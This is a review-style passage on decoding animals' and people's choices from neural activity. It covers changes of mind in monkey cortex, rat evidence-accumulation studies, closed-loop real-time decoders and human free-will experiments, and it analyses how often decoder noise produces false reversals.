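Kiani, Cueva and colleagues (2014), in *Dynamics of Neural Population Responses in Prefrontal Cortex Indicate Changes of Mind*, recorded in two monkeys from the prearcuate gyrus, a part of prefrontal cortex close to the FEF. An array of 96 electrodes recorded 100 to 250 units per session. A unit is a single neuron or a few neurons whose spikes the researchers could not tell apart. The monkeys watched moving dots for 800 milliseconds, waited through a delay of unpredictable length, and made a saccade when the central point disappeared.

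The researchers trained logistic decoders to predict the monkey's eventual choice from spike counts in 100-millisecond windows. On held-out trials, accuracy was near chance when the dots appeared and began to climb about 200 milliseconds later. It averaged 86% in the last 100 milliseconds of the delay and was almost perfect just before the saccade. At the end of the delay, a single unit predicted only 56% of choices on average, and the whole population predicted choices better than the best single unit.

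On most trials, the decoded decision variable moved away from zero and stayed on one side of it. On a minority of trials, it crossed zero during the delay, and Kiani and colleagues treated these crossings as candidate changes of mind.

Because the delay was unpredictable, the researchers could partly check whether the decoder tracked the monkey's preference during a trial. Short and long trials were the same until the signal to move, so the choices on short trials show what the monkey would probably have done if a long trial had ended early. The researchers sorted the trials into five groups by delay and decoded the choice just before the signal. Accuracy was 76% for the shortest delays and 87% for the longest, so the decoder was a reasonable guide to the monkey's current preference well before the end of a long trial.

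The reversals also resembled the changes of mind that Resulaj and colleagues saw in people's hand movements. They were more common when the motion was weak, and they went from the wrong target to the correct one more often than the other way around. They became rarer as the delay went on, as expected if the monkey was increasingly likely to have committed to a choice.

### False reversals from decoder noise

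A decoder can show a reversal even if the monkey's preference is steady. Suppose a noiseless decoder would give the same log odds throughout a trial, but each reading has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows how often the readings would have the wrong sign or appear to reverse.

| Steady log odds | One reading has the wrong sign | Two readings disagree | At least one reversal in five readings |
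|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 43% | 84% |
| 1 | 16% | 27% | 58% |
| 2 | 2% | 4% | 11% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

Noise matters most near zero, where a small error can change the sign. Taking more readings gives more chances for a false reversal.

The same reasoning suggests how many reversals noise could have produced in the prefrontal recordings. If a decoder is right 80% of the time at each of two moments and its errors are independent, its two answers will differ on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of trials without any change of mind. At 87% accuracy, they will differ on 23%. Kiani and colleagues plotted similar reversal rates, which fell from roughly a third of the steps between decoding times early in the delay to about a fifth late in the delay.

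Noise probably accounts for fewer reversals than this calculation suggests, because errors on the same trial are unlikely to be fully independent. But an accuracy of 76 to 87% is still too low to establish that most of the reversals were real. The researchers also found fewer reversals when they used one decoder for the whole delay instead of training a separate one for each of the five times, so some of the original reversals may have come from differences between the decoders.

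Noise could also explain why the reversals resembled changes of mind. Weak motion leaves the decision variable closer to zero, where noise causes more false reversals. False reversals also become rarer later in the delay if the decoder becomes more accurate, as this one did.

Less obviously, an improvement in decoding during the delay can also produce the excess of corrections. Suppose the monkey settles on the correct target at the start of every trial with strong motion and never wavers, and the decoder identifies that target on 76% of trials early in the delay and 87% late in it. Apparent corrections must then outnumber apparent new errors by 11 per 100 trials. If the monkey settles on the correct target on only 60% of trials with weak motion, the same improvement in decoding produces an excess of about 2 per 100. The excess therefore grows with the strength of the motion, as the researchers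 found.

The researchers also found that monkeys were no more accurate on trials with a reversal than on other trials with the same motion strength and delay, and inferred that the reversals had made up for a bad start on those trials. But accuracy could also be unchanged if the reversals had nothing to do with the monkey's preference.

Kiani and colleagues acknowledge that a change of sign is a lenient criterion that can include false reversals. They tried stricter criteria and report that their conclusions did not depend on which one they used. A further test would compare how well the same early reading predicts the choice on short and long trials. If monkeys change their minds in the extra time, the reading should predict the choice less well on long trials. For example, if the reading is right about the current preference 76% of the time and the preference later reverses on 10% of trials,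 the reading should match the final choice on only 71%. If the monkeys never change their minds, it should do equally well on short and long trials.

### Training on choices with one possible answer

Training on the eventual choice also mislabels some early activity. If a monkey favours left early in a trial and later chooses right, the early activity is labelled "right". The decoder then learns partly from wrong labels, and it is marked wrong when it correctly reads the early preference. The labels are least reliable on trials with the most changes of mind, which are the most important trials for studying deliberation.

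In *Vacillation, indecision and hesitation in moment-by-moment decoding of monkey motor cortex*, Kaufman and colleagues (2015) dealt with this by training their decoder on trials with only one possible answer. Two monkeys, J and N, saw two targets in a maze of virtual barriers on a screen. After a delay of up to a second, they had to trace a path to either target with a finger, and both targets earned the same reward. On forced-choice trials a barrier completely blocked one target, while on free-choice trials the monkey could reach both. The monkeys almost never reached toward a blocked target, so on forced-choice trials the researchers could be fairly sure which reach a monkey was planning soon after the maze appeared.

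The recordings came from the dorsal premotor cortex (PMd) and the primary motor cortex, with 96 to 196 units in total. The linear decoder used the same weights at every moment, so switching between decoders could not cause a reversal in its output. Kaufman and colleagues compared the decoder's final output, 200 milliseconds before the hand moved, with the reach that followed.

| | Monkey J | Monkey N |
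|---|---|---|
| Forced choices (held out) | 99% | 94% |
| Free choices | 96% | 88% |

The free-choice figures are for the datasets with at least 1,000 trials. In monkey N's two smaller datasets, accuracy on free choices was 80%. These results are also from favourable recordings. The researchers left out one of monkey N's sessions, and one of the two maze types in its other sessions, because they could not decode the choice.

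Accuracy on free choices is a good test of this kind of decoder because it was trained only on forced choices. A decoder trained on free choices might rely on a pattern peculiar to those trials, such as a preference for one side after a reward. One trained on forced choices can predict free choices accurately only if planning a reach produces similar neural activity whether or not the monkey had an alternative. Activity in these areas was similar. Of 104 units with a clear preference for one reach, 102 preferred the same reach on both kinds of trial, and retraining on free choices did not improve the decoder.

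Any reversals decoded on forced-choice trials also give an estimate of the decoder's false-alarm rate, because there is little reason for a change of mind on those trials.

### Steady plans, vacillation and indecision

On most free-choice trials, the decoder indicated one target soon after the maze appeared and kept indicating it. Decoding accuracy on forced choices levelled off after about 200 to 250 milliseconds, and most units' activity developed at almost the same speed on free choices. The monkeys therefore seem to have formed an initial plan about as fast when they had to choose as when they only had to find the open path.

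A reversal had to be large to count as a vacillation. At one moment the decoder's output had to be at least ten times as likely to come from a forced choice of one target as from a forced choice of the other, and at another moment the opposite had to hold. In log odds, this means reaching both +2.3 and −2.3. With a steady preference of 0.5 and the same noise as before, this requirement reduces the chance of a false reversal in five readings from 84% to about 0.2%.

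On some trials, the researchers moved a barrier during the delay, which made changes of mind more or less likely. As expected, large reversals in the decoder's output were more common when changes of mind were more likely.

| Trial | Large reversals |
|---|---|
| One target blocked throughout | 2% |
| Both targets open throughout, barriers unchanged | 13% |
| Blocked target opened, monkey chose it | 40% |
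| Blocked target opened, monkey chose the other one | 5% |
| Hard target became easy, monkey chose it | 41% |
| Hard target became easy, monkey chose the one that was easy throughout | 12% |

Nothing on the screen changed during the 13% of free-choice trials with vacillation, so the researchers considered these changes of mind spontaneous. The rate varied from 3% to 24% across the seven datasets, but in each one it was higher than on forced choices. The 2% rate on forced choices may underestimate false alarms on free choices, because a weaker preference would leave the decoder's output closer to zero. But the criterion for vacillation is demanding, so this probably doesn't explain most of the difference.

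Kaufman and colleagues also tested the decoder against behaviour by moving a barrier. On some trials that began with both targets open, the barrier blocked one of them at about the time of the signal to move. The blocked target was chosen at random, so the monkey had sometimes planned a reach that was no longer possible. When the decoder had indicated the newly blocked target, monkey J took 68 milliseconds longer to start moving, presumably because it had to make a new plan. Monkey N took 24 milliseconds longer, a difference that could have been due to chance. At least in monkey J, the decoder was picking up a plan at that moment that affected what the animal did next. However, this tested the decoder's readings in general, not specifically those that followed a spontaneous reversal.

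The researchers also decoded the two areas separately, since noise in one set of electrodes should not appear in the other. The two decoders indicated the same target at 80 to 86% of time points in monkey J's datasets and 67% in the one dataset tested from monkey N, about what the researchers expected given each decoder's accuracy. The two areas often but not always showed the same vacillation. Even a vacillation that appears in both areas could be a shared fluctuation in activity that would not have changed the reach.

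Indecision, a delay in forming any clear plan, was apparent in only one dataset. When monkey J had to move as soon as the maze appeared, its reaction time was 56 milliseconds longer with two open targets than with one. On the slowest of these free choices, 100 milliseconds after the maze appeared, the decoder tended to point to the target the monkey did not go on to choose.

Changes in the decoded choice did not explain every delay. In another dataset from monkey J, the monkey was about 21 milliseconds slower when a second target became available and it still chose the original one. Even on the slowest of these trials, the decoded choice stayed on the original target. Kaufman and colleagues call this hesitation, a delay in carrying out an unchanged plan. If the monkey was considering the new option, this decoder did not detect it.

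### Values under consideration in orbitofrontal cortex

An animal can consider an option without planning to choose it. Erin Rich and Joni Wallis (2016), in *Decoding subjective decisions from orbitofrontal cortex*, looked for signs of this in monkeys choosing between pictures that predicted different rewards. They too trained their decoder on unambiguous cases, in which the monkey saw only one picture. The decoder learned which patterns of activity in the orbitofrontal cortex went with each picture's value. They then applied it to trials with two pictures.

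During a single choice, the decoded state alternated between the values of the two pictures. The monkeys chose faster when the activity strongly represented the value of the picture they would choose, and more slowly when it switched back and forth or represented the other picture's value for longer. The decoder could also output values that were not on offer in that trial, but it did so less often than it output the two available values, so the alternation was not just random switching among all the values the decoder had learned.

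These switches mean something different from the reversals in motor cortex. A decoder of planned movement places activity on one scale from left to right, so crossing zero means the favoured action has changed. A decoder of value indicates which option's worth the neurons currently represent, wherever that option is on the screen. A monkey might prefer the left picture throughout and still represent the value of the right one several times while comparing them. Counting every switch as a change of mind would therefore overstate how often the monkey's preference reversed.

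Decoding value may therefore reveal more of the comparison, but it predicts the choice less directly, because the state at any one moment might correspond to the option the monkey is about to reject. How often and how strongly each value appears over the whole deliberation is more informative.

The alternation might also depend on where the monkey looks. Rich and Wallis found that gaze direction did not explain the states they decoded, but *Gaze-centered gating, reactivation, and reevaluation of economic value in orbitofrontal cortex* reports a strong link between gaze and orbitofrontal activity in a different task. Two monkeys saw two risky offers one after the other, on opposite sides of the screen, each followed by a delay with a blank screen. During the delays, they tended to look at the places where the offers had been. Orbitofrontal activity then reflected the value of the offer that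 had appeared where they were looking, even if it was not the most recent one. The longer they looked at one of these places, the more likely they were to choose the offer that had appeared there.

In this second task, eye tracking alone would reveal some of the same alternation. But fluctuations in the neurons' firing were also related to the upcoming choice, which suggests that the monkeys were re-evaluating the offers and not just remembering where the offers had been. The two experiments differed in whether the options stayed visible, which may be why gaze mattered only in the second.

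### Reversals predicted from behaviour

The evidence for reversals in monkeys' prefrontal and motor cortex has the same basic weakness. Researchers found the reversals in the neural activity and then looked for signs that they were real, but never used a reversal to trigger the end of a trial and see which option the monkey would choose. In a rat experiment, researchers instead predicted when the animal should change its mind and then checked the neural activity.

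In *Stable choice coding in rat frontal orienting fields*, Boyd-Meredith, Piet and colleagues (2022) trained five rats to listen to clicks from two speakers. One speaker produced an average of 38 clicks per second and the other 2, and the rates swapped at random about once a second. The sound stopped after 0.5 to 2 seconds, and the rat got water if it went to the side that was clicking faster at the end. Because the faster side could change at any time, the best strategy was to give older clicks less weight, and the rats' choices showed that they did this.

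The researchers fitted a leaky accumulation model to each rat's choices, using an average of about 108,000 trials per animal. The model used each trial's clicks and final choice to estimate when the accumulated evidence switched from favouring one side to the other. It used no neural data, so noise in the recordings could not have created these switches.

They then examined the frontal orienting fields, an area of rat cortex that helps to prepare turning movements. Of 579 active neurons, 103 fired differently before left and right choices. Assuming that evidence takes 100 milliseconds to affect these neurons, a delay taken from earlier work, the researchers found that the share of neurons whose firing distinguished the two sides was lowest at the moment the model predicted a reversal. Firing rates then shifted toward those for the newly favoured side. The neurons' activity matched the predicted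 reversals better than the actual swaps between speakers, which suggests that it followed the accumulated evidence and not just the latest clicks.

This result makes it much more plausible that frontal activity follows an animal's changing preference, including preferences it later abandons. But the result is an average over many reversals for each neuron. Boyd-Meredith and colleagues also left out predicted reversals in the first and last 200 milliseconds of a trial and those that were immediately undone. The experiment therefore does not show how often a reversal decoded on a single trial would be genuine. Its reversals also came mostly from changes in the sensory evidence, so we can infer little from it about the spontaneous vacillations in monkey motor cortex.

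*Neural population dynamics underlying evidence accumulation in multiple rat brain regions* describes how researchers looked for reversals on single trials of a clicks task in which the speakers did not swap. They estimated the accumulated evidence from neural activity and counted a reversal only if the estimate stayed on each side of the decision threshold for at least 50 milliseconds and exceeded a magnitude of 2 at some point within that period. These apparent changes of mind were common in the anterior dorsal striatum but rare in the frontal orienting fields.

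The low frontal rate does not contradict Boyd-Meredith's result, since rats had less reason to change their minds when the faster side stayed the same. The difference between the areas is harder to interpret. The striatum might reflect brief changes in the evidence that never become a new plan to move, or the estimate from striatal neurons might be less reliable. An experimenter could test these explanations by ending trials immediately after a striatal reversal and checking whether the rat goes to the newly indicated side. Peixoto and colleagues ran this test on reversals in monkey motor cortex by decoding in real time.

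## Decoding in real time and acting on the result

If a decoder indicates left at 400 milliseconds and the monkey reaches right a second later, either the decoder was wrong or the monkey changed its mind. An experimenter who decodes after the session cannot tell which. Peixoto and colleagues decoded during the trial and stopped the dots as soon as the decision variable met a condition they had set beforehand. The monkey then had to answer at once, so its choice showed which target it favoured at about the time of the reading. This design is called closed-loop because the animal's neural activity determines what happens next in the experiment.

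### A decoder fast enough to interrupt

The two monkeys, H and F, answered by reaching for one of two targets. The decoder updated its log odds every 10 milliseconds from the latest 50 to 100 milliseconds of spikes. When a reading met the condition, the dots vanished within 34 milliseconds. The decoder's weights did not need constant refitting, and in monkey H one set lasted for the first 14 sessions.

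On trials that ran to the end, the decoder became more accurate than chance about 175 milliseconds after the dots appeared in monkey H and 215 milliseconds in monkey F. By the end of the longest displays, it correctly predicted 99% of monkey H's choices and 98% of monkey F's. Its accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of that of a decoder run after the session, so decoding in real time sacrificed little accuracy. Kubota reports in *Stanford researchers observe decision making in the brain* that Peixoto could predict the monkey's choice correctly 80 to 90% of the time by watching only the decoded trace, without knowing which way the dots were moving.

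These figures say little about deliberation, because the monkey has often made up its mind before a long display ends.

### Checking the odds against forced answers

To test the decoder while the monkeys were still deciding, the researchers stopped the dots when the decision variable reached a set level. The levels were log odds from 0.5 to 5, in steps of 0.5. At level 3, for example, the dots vanished when the decision variable came within 0.25 of +3 or −3. Under the logistic function, the monkey should then choose the indicated target 95% of the time. Over more than 5,000 trials stopped this way, the observed frequencies differed from the predicted ones by an average of 1.7 percentage points in monkey H and 1.9 in monkey F.

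A decoder is calibrated if its predicted odds match the observed frequencies, which is different from being accurate. If the ten levels had occurred equally often, a perfectly calibrated decoder would have predicted only about 89% of the choices, because many of the interruptions came when the odds were still close to even. The match was not guaranteed, because the researchers had trained the decoder on choices that monkeys made at the end of full trials but tested it on choices that they forced partway through.

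The calibration was about equally good for short and long displays but differed modestly between weak and strong motion. How fast the decision variable was changing also affected how well it predicted the choice. One likely reason is that motion on the screen takes 170 to 180 milliseconds to affect these neurons, so the last dots before an interruption came too late to show up in the reading but could still influence the answer.

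The researchers also tested how much the decoder improved predictions of the choice. Motion energy, the movement actually present in each trial's random dots, predicted the choice on 74.5% of trials in monkey H and 71.5% in monkey F. Adding the average decision variable for the same coherence and time in the trial raised accuracy by two to three percentage points, while adding the decision variable from the trial itself raised it by more than ten. The trial's own decision variable, used alone, was only 1 to 2.5 points less accurate than all three predictors together. The fluctuations that averaging removes therefore contained most of the extra information about the choice.

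Recent activity predicted the choice best. Log odds of the same size predicted it less well when the researchers used earlier readings, up to 400 milliseconds before the dots stopped. If the monkeys had settled on a target early and kept to it, an old reading of 3 should have predicted the choice roughly as well as a new one. So on many trials the preference was probably still developing shortly before the dots stopped.

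An intermediate value is ambiguous even when the decoder is well calibrated. Log odds of 1 correspond to a 73% chance of a rightward choice. The monkey might be wavering, in a brain state that would lead it to choose right 73 times out of 100. Or it might firmly favour right on 73 of 100 trials and left on the other 27, and the decoder can't tell these trials apart. The predictions would match the observed choices equally well in both cases. To find out whether the monkey is wavering, an experimenter has to test whether its choice can still be influenced.

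### Stopping after an apparent change of mind

In another experiment, the researchers stopped the dots when the decision variable changed sign. A change counted only if the variable reached a minimum size on each side of zero and kept its sign for long enough before and after the switch. These candidate changes of mind occurred in 5 to 10% of trials, according to Peixoto and Verhein's account for the Simons Foundation. Because they were so infrequent, very few trials in ordinary recordings would happen to end just after a reversal. The closed loop ended a trial every time it detected one, which let the researchers collect 985 reversals from monkey H and 1,727 from monkey F.

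The monkeys usually chose the target that the decoder had switched to. If the reversals had been brief errors around a steady preference, the monkeys would mostly have chosen the original target. In monkey F, the predicted and observed frequencies differed by an average of 3.8 percentage points, compared with 1.9 on trials without a detected reversal. In monkey H, the difference was 9.3 points, and the decoder was overconfident.

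Peixoto and colleagues infer that something about the earlier course of the decision still influenced monkey H. Perhaps some of the original preference survived in neurons that the decoder did not capture. A small share of false reversals would also make accuracy lower than predicted. Suppose the decoder always gives the new target a 90% chance, but on some trials the reversal is false and the monkey has a 90% chance of choosing the original target. If about 12% of reversals were false, accuracy would fall below the prediction by the same 9.3 points.

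The reversals also showed three patterns that the researchers expected from earlier work on changes of mind. They were more common with weak and intermediate motion than with strong motion, they became rarer later in the trial, and they corrected mistakes more often than they introduced them (530 to 242 in monkey H and 1,046 to 443 in monkey F). They also tended to happen earlier with stronger motion. The researchers note that the decoder's training did not build in these patterns. But decoder noise can also produce the three expected patterns, as in the prefrontal recordings, so the choices after the interruptions are better evidence.

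Those choices confirm only the preference after the switch. The researchers could not stop the same trial before the switch to confirm the earlier preference, so they relied on the calibration from the first experiment. Because reversals are rare, even a small error rate matters. Suppose that in 1,000 trials the early log odds are 3 in one direction or the other. About 950 readings will be right and 50 wrong. If the monkey really changes its mind on 4% of the 950, that makes 38 genuine reversals. If the decoder later corrects 45 of its 50 errors, those will look like reversals too. That makes 83 apparent reversals, or about 8% of trials, which is within the range the researchers observed, but more than half would be false. Requiring the sign of the log odds to hold steady should remove many of these errors if they are brief, but not if they last.

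Fluctuations in the dots' motion did not explain when the reversals happened. Among trials of the same coherence and direction, motion energy in the 100 milliseconds that should have caused the switch did not predict the switch's direction or speed. But in Resulaj and colleagues' experiment, late fluctuations in the dots tended to favour the choice people switched to. The reversals in the monkeys may therefore have come mainly from noise or other activity inside the brain, though some could be noise in the decoder.

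### Adding motion at a chosen moment

The third experiment tested whether the choice could still be influenced. When the log odds reached 1, 2, 3 or 4 in either direction, the researchers added a 200-millisecond pulse that made the motion slightly more rightward or leftward, with the direction chosen at random, and then stopped the dots. They kept the change in coherence small, at 2 percentage points for monkey H and 4.5 for monkey F, so that the monkeys would not notice the pulses and change their strategy. They used pulses only when the motion was already weak, and the pulses did not affect which answer earned a reward.

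Such small pulses have small effects, so the experiment needed nearly 40,000 trials. On average, the pulses slightly shifted both the decision variable and the choice in the direction of the pulse. The shift in the decision variable was larger when the log odds were low at the start of the pulse. This makes it less likely that low log odds are just poor readings of a firm preference. At least on average, low log odds accompany a state in which new evidence can still affect the decision.

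High log odds also tend to come later in the trial, so the smaller effect might be due to time instead. The researchers sorted the trials into eight groups by how long the dots had been on, subtracted the average pulse effect for each group and motion strength, and checked whether the remainder still varied with log odds. They also did the reverse, grouping trials by log odds and checking for an effect of time. The pulse effect shrank as either log odds or time increased, with the other held fixed. The effect of time was clear in each monkey separately. The effect of log odds was weaker, and some of the tests on individual monkeys were not statistically significant.

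Common models of decision-making make different predictions about these pulses:

| Model | Less effect at high log odds | Less effect later, at the same log odds |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulation without a bound | no | no |
| Diffusion with fixed bounds | yes | no |
| Competing attractors with no separate stopping rule | yes | no |
| Accumulation with collapsing bounds or urgency | yes | yes |
| Monkeys H and F | yes | yes |

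Without a bound, a pulse adds the same amount whatever the current total. With a fixed bound, a pulse has no effect once the total has reached the bound, which happens more often at high log odds. But two trials with the same total are equally far from the bound, even if one has lasted three times as long. In an attractor network, the response to a pulse also depends on the current state, not on how long the network took to reach it. If the bound collapses or urgency grows, the same total is closer to ending the decision later in the trial. Peixoto and colleagues therefore reject the standard forms of the unbounded, fixed-bound and attractor models, and keep models with a collapsing bound or growing urgency. The decision variable also changed more and more slowly on displays longer than about 600 milliseconds, which is another sign of a bound.

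The case against fixed bounds and attractors is less secure than the case against accumulation without a bound, because it assumes that the decoded value is close to the true one. For example, in a model with fixed bounds, the monkey might have committed on 10% of trials by 300 milliseconds and on 60% by 900. If the decoder is noisy, a decoded value of 1 might be half as likely on a committed trial as on an uncommitted one. Among trials with that value, about 5% would then be committed at the earlier time and 43% at the later time, so the average pulse effect would fall by about 40% even though the bound never moved. Better recordings would reduce this problem, since elapsed time should add little to a precise reading of the total if the bound is fixed.

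The decline in the average effect may also come from sudden drops on individual trials, since steps at different times can average to a ramp. *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions* supports the idea that rats commit abruptly, but the researchers estimated the time of commitment after the experiment. A closed-loop version would deliver evidence just before or just after the decoder detected commitment.

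### A preference for a reach

Peixoto and colleagues point out that they sampled relatively few neurons in one part of the brain and applied a linear decoder to short windows of activity. They also define their decision variable broadly, as anything in the activity that predicts the choice, so it may include more than accumulated evidence.

One such signal is the plan to move. In *Macaque dorsal premotor cortex exhibits decision-related activity…*, Wang, Montanède and colleagues (2019) separated the judgment from the plan. Two monkeys, T and Z, had to touch the target that matched the colour of most of the squares on a checkerboard. In the usual order, the coloured targets appeared first, so a monkey could plan its reach while judging the checkerboard. In the reverse order, the monkey saw the checkerboard before it knew which colour would be on which side.

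With the hardest checkerboards, monkey Z took 529 milliseconds to start its reach when the targets appeared before the checkerboard. When the checkerboard came first, it started its reach only 342 milliseconds after the targets appeared and was just as accurate, so it had probably decided on a colour while it waited. Yet during the wait, activity differed between the colours in hardly any of the 603 units that Wang and colleagues recorded in the two monkeys' PMd. Once the targets appeared, PMd activity varied with the direction of the reach, the strength of the evidence and the reaction time. Monkey T was slower when the checkerboard came first, so its behaviour is harder to interpret.

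A decoder trained on PMd would therefore have performed close to chance while monkey Z judged the colour. Decoding works in the dot task because the monkey knows from the start which reach goes with which direction. Long training probably strengthens this link. In an unfamiliar problem, or one whose answer does not correspond to a known movement, motor cortex might carry no decodable signal about the choice until deliberation was over.

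Motor activity may also reflect how long the trial has lasted. *Integrated neural dynamics of sensorimotor decisions and actions* reports that activity in PMd and M1 shifted with elapsed time, while activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex shifted with the evidence but hardly at all with time. If a signal that grows during the trial amplifies the difference between left and right in motor cortex, the same evidence will produce higher log odds later in the trial. The calibration would still hold, because the odds describe what the monkey will do, not how much evidence it has.

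Decoding is simpler with only two targets because a single number, the log odds, can track the monkey's preference. But log odds near zero might mean either that the monkey favours neither target or that it is strongly drawn to both.

### Real-time decoding since 2021

Later real-time work in primates has mostly decoded movements the animal already knows it should make. In *Decoding motor plans using a closed-loop ultrasonic brain–machine interface*, Griggs, Norman and colleagues (2023) used ultrasound to measure changes in blood volume in the posterior parietal cortex of two monkeys. A cue showed each monkey where to look, and after a delay the decoder's prediction replaced the eye movement. The monkey was rewarded if it had kept its eyes still and the prediction was correct.

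With two directions, average accuracy was 75 to 80% in one monkey and 62 to 67% in the other. With eight directions, it reached 34 to 45% in example sessions from the better monkey, where chance was 12.5%. The method can image several brain areas at once, and a decoder trained on one day's data still worked weeks later. But it produced only two images per second and each prediction used three, whereas a decision about moving dots can be over before the second image.

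Choices that depend on judgment have received less attention. *Using economic value signals from primate prefrontal cortex in neuro-engineering applications* notes that very few studies have tried to build brain–machine interfaces on abstract signals such as economic value. In 2021, Kubota reported that Krishna Shenoy's laboratory, which had helped develop the real-time decoder, was already repeating the dot experiments with people who have neural implants because of neurological conditions.

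In all three monkey experiments, the researchers intervened on the display rather than on the neurons. Weiss, Borsa and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive state-space control framework for driving decision variables*, propose stimulating the neurons themselves, based on their decoded activity. They recorded from the parietal cortex of mice accumulating evidence, fitted a model of the hidden decision variables, and designed a controller to push those variables along a chosen path by using light to excite some neurons and inhibit others. The controller worked from moment to moment in simulations with realistic limits on the stimulation. Using it in a living animal could show whether changing the decision variable also changes the choice.

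## Predicting a choice before the evidence or the urge to act

Peixoto and colleagues' decoder did no better than chance until about 200 milliseconds after the dots appeared. Other researchers have tried to predict choices from earlier activity, before a monkey has anything to judge or before a person reports an urge to move. Some have succeeded, but the predictions are usually weak, and they could come from a decision, a leaning toward one option, or a general readiness to respond.

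### Readiness to respond in premotor cortex

Boucher, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Initial conditions combine with sensory evidence to induce decision-related dynamics*, analysed recordings of 996 PMd units from two monkeys doing the same red-green checkerboard task as Genkin and colleagues' monkeys. The targets appeared 400 to 1,000 milliseconds before the checkerboard, and each colour's side was random. Reaction times varied widely even between checkerboards of equal difficulty.

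PMd activity before the checkerboard appeared explained part of this variation. Averaged over 51 sessions, the difficulty of the checkerboard explained 6.3% of the variance in the monkeys' reaction times. Adding the spikes from the last 20 milliseconds before it appeared raised this to 13.7%, so the earlier activity explained about as much of the variance as the difficulty did.

The same activity did not predict the choice. Decoders averaged 50.08% accuracy, where chance was 50%, and they beat decoders trained on shuffled data in only one session of 51. They did no better when restricted to the hardest checkerboards and the fastest or slowest responses.

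The previous trial accounted for some of the differences in readiness. Correct responses took an average of 487 milliseconds after an error and 446 after another correct response, and activity before the checkerboard appeared differed correspondingly. In a race model, this would be like starting both accumulators closer to their bounds or further from them. Shifting the starting point in a drift diffusion model could not produce this effect, because moving it closer to one bound moves it further from the other.

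Boucher and colleagues suggest that the random target positions discouraged the monkeys from planning a reach in advance. They note that LIP activity before the stimulus did predict choices in an earlier experiment with weak dot motion. The result in PMd may therefore depend on the task.

### Expectations and habits

A monkey has good reason to lean toward one answer if that answer is usually correct. Langlois, Charlton and Goris (2025) recorded from the prefrontal cortex while monkeys judged ambiguous visual stimuli drawn from one of two distributions, so the monkeys' expectations varied. These expectations shifted the decoded decision variable before the stimulus appeared, like a biased starting point in a diffusion model. They also affected how it changed while the stimulus was on the screen. When the decision variable moved over a smaller range, the monkeys' judgments were more biased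 and less sensitive to the stimulus.

Monkeys also develop biases that don't help them choose correctly. Mochol, Kiani and Moreno-Bote (2021), in *Prefrontal cortex represents heuristics that shape choice bias*, reanalysed recordings from two monkeys' prearcuate gyrus, the area where Kiani and colleagues had looked for changes of mind. The direction of the dots was independent from trial to trial, so earlier trials gave no information about the right answer. Yet the monkeys favoured one target for tens to hundreds of trials at a time, and each choice was also influenced by the previous one and its outcome.

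The researchers estimated the bias on each trial from behaviour alone. They then tried to predict the upcoming choice from the activity of 169 to 250 units in the 800 milliseconds before the dots appeared. Their decoder was right on 52% of all trials, 54% of difficult trials and 50% of easy ones, and beat chance in seven of 16 sessions. They could decode the previous choice from activity in the same period with 81% accuracy.

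If the monkeys had sometimes already decided, a decoder trained on their choices should have detected information that a decoder trained on the estimated bias missed. Combining the two improved accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points over the bias decoder alone, a difference that could have been due to chance. The bias decoder was right on 54% of trials, slightly more often than the choice decoder. One likely reason is that each choice depends mostly on dots the monkey has not yet seen, which makes choices a noisy label for activity before the stimulus.

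The bias shifted the decision variable before the dots appeared. The shift lasted for the first few hundred milliseconds of motion, and longer when the motion was weak. It was gone by the end of the display, so strong evidence could easily outweigh it. The bias reduced the monkeys' accuracy by less than one percentage point, which may be why training did not eliminate it.

Choices between rewards show the same pattern. In Maoz, Rutishauser and colleagues (2013), *Predeliberation activity in prefrontal cortex and striatum*, monkeys chose between a small amount of juice and a larger amount that usually came later. The delays and positions of the two offers varied randomly. When the monkey found the offers about equally attractive, the activity of 29 of 105 neurons in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex during the 1.5 seconds before the offers appeared predicted whether it would look left or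 right. When one offer was clearly better, only eight neurons predicted the choice, a number that chance could produce. If the monkeys had already settled on a side, their choices between unequal offers should have been predictable too.

### Free choices and self-timed movements in people

In some experiments, people have no evidence to judge. They move when they feel like it, so the researchers ask them when they first felt the urge to move.

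In 1983 Benjamin Libet and colleagues had people watch a spot circling a clock face, flex a hand whenever they wanted to, and report where the spot had been when they first felt the urge. Scalp electrodes picked up the readiness potential, a slow negative shift in voltage, from about 550 milliseconds before the movement, while participants reported feeling the urge about 200 milliseconds before it. The participants did not choose between options, and the researchers had to average about 40 movements to see the potential clearly.

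Itzhak Fried and colleagues (2011) used a similar clock with epilepsy patients who had brain electrodes for medical reasons. The patients pressed a key when they felt like it. Many neurons in the medial frontal cortex gradually changed their firing over the last 1.5 seconds before the reported urge. The researchers pooled 256 neurons from the supplementary motor area, which helps prepare movements, and trained a decoder to distinguish activity close to the urge from activity earlier in the trial.

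In *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain*, Soon, Brass and colleagues (2008) had participants lie in a brain scanner, watch letters that changed every half-second, and press a left or right button of their choice when they felt the urge. Participants then reported which letter had been on the screen when they decided. They pressed the button 21.6 seconds into the trial on average, and placed 88.6% of their decisions in the last second before the press. The study's decoder used patterns of blood-oxygen signals from small regions of the brain.

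| | Participants | What the researchers distinguished | Chance | Time before the reported urge or decision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libet and colleagues | 5 | Averages only, no prediction | none | 350 ms | none |
| Fried and colleagues | 12 | Activity near the urge from earlier activity | 50% | 700 ms | over 80% |
| Soon and colleagues | 14 | Left press from right press | 50% | 7 s | about 60% |

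The accuracies are not comparable, because Fried's decoder detected that an urge was near, while Soon's predicted which button the person would press. The earliest information about the button came from the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, and from a region of the parietal cortex. Since blood flow responds slowly, the neural activity may have occurred as much as 10 seconds before the reported decision. In *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI*, Bode, He and colleagues (2011) repeated the experiment with a more powerful scanner, concentrating on the frontopolar cortex. *Timing and awareness of movement decisions* reports an accuracy of 55 to 60% for such predictions.

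An error of a few hundred milliseconds in reporting the urge would matter a great deal for Libet's result, but it could not explain a lead of seven seconds. *Free Will and Neuroscience* describes Soon's finding as an unconscious process that has already "decided" while the person still believes the choice is open. An accuracy of 60% does not establish this, because it could come from either a settled decision that the scanner measures poorly or a slight leaning that it measures well.

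### How backward alignment makes noise look like preparation

Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene (2012) proposed that the readiness potential is mostly random fluctuation. The fluctuation looks like preparation because researchers align the trials to the movement and average the activity before it.

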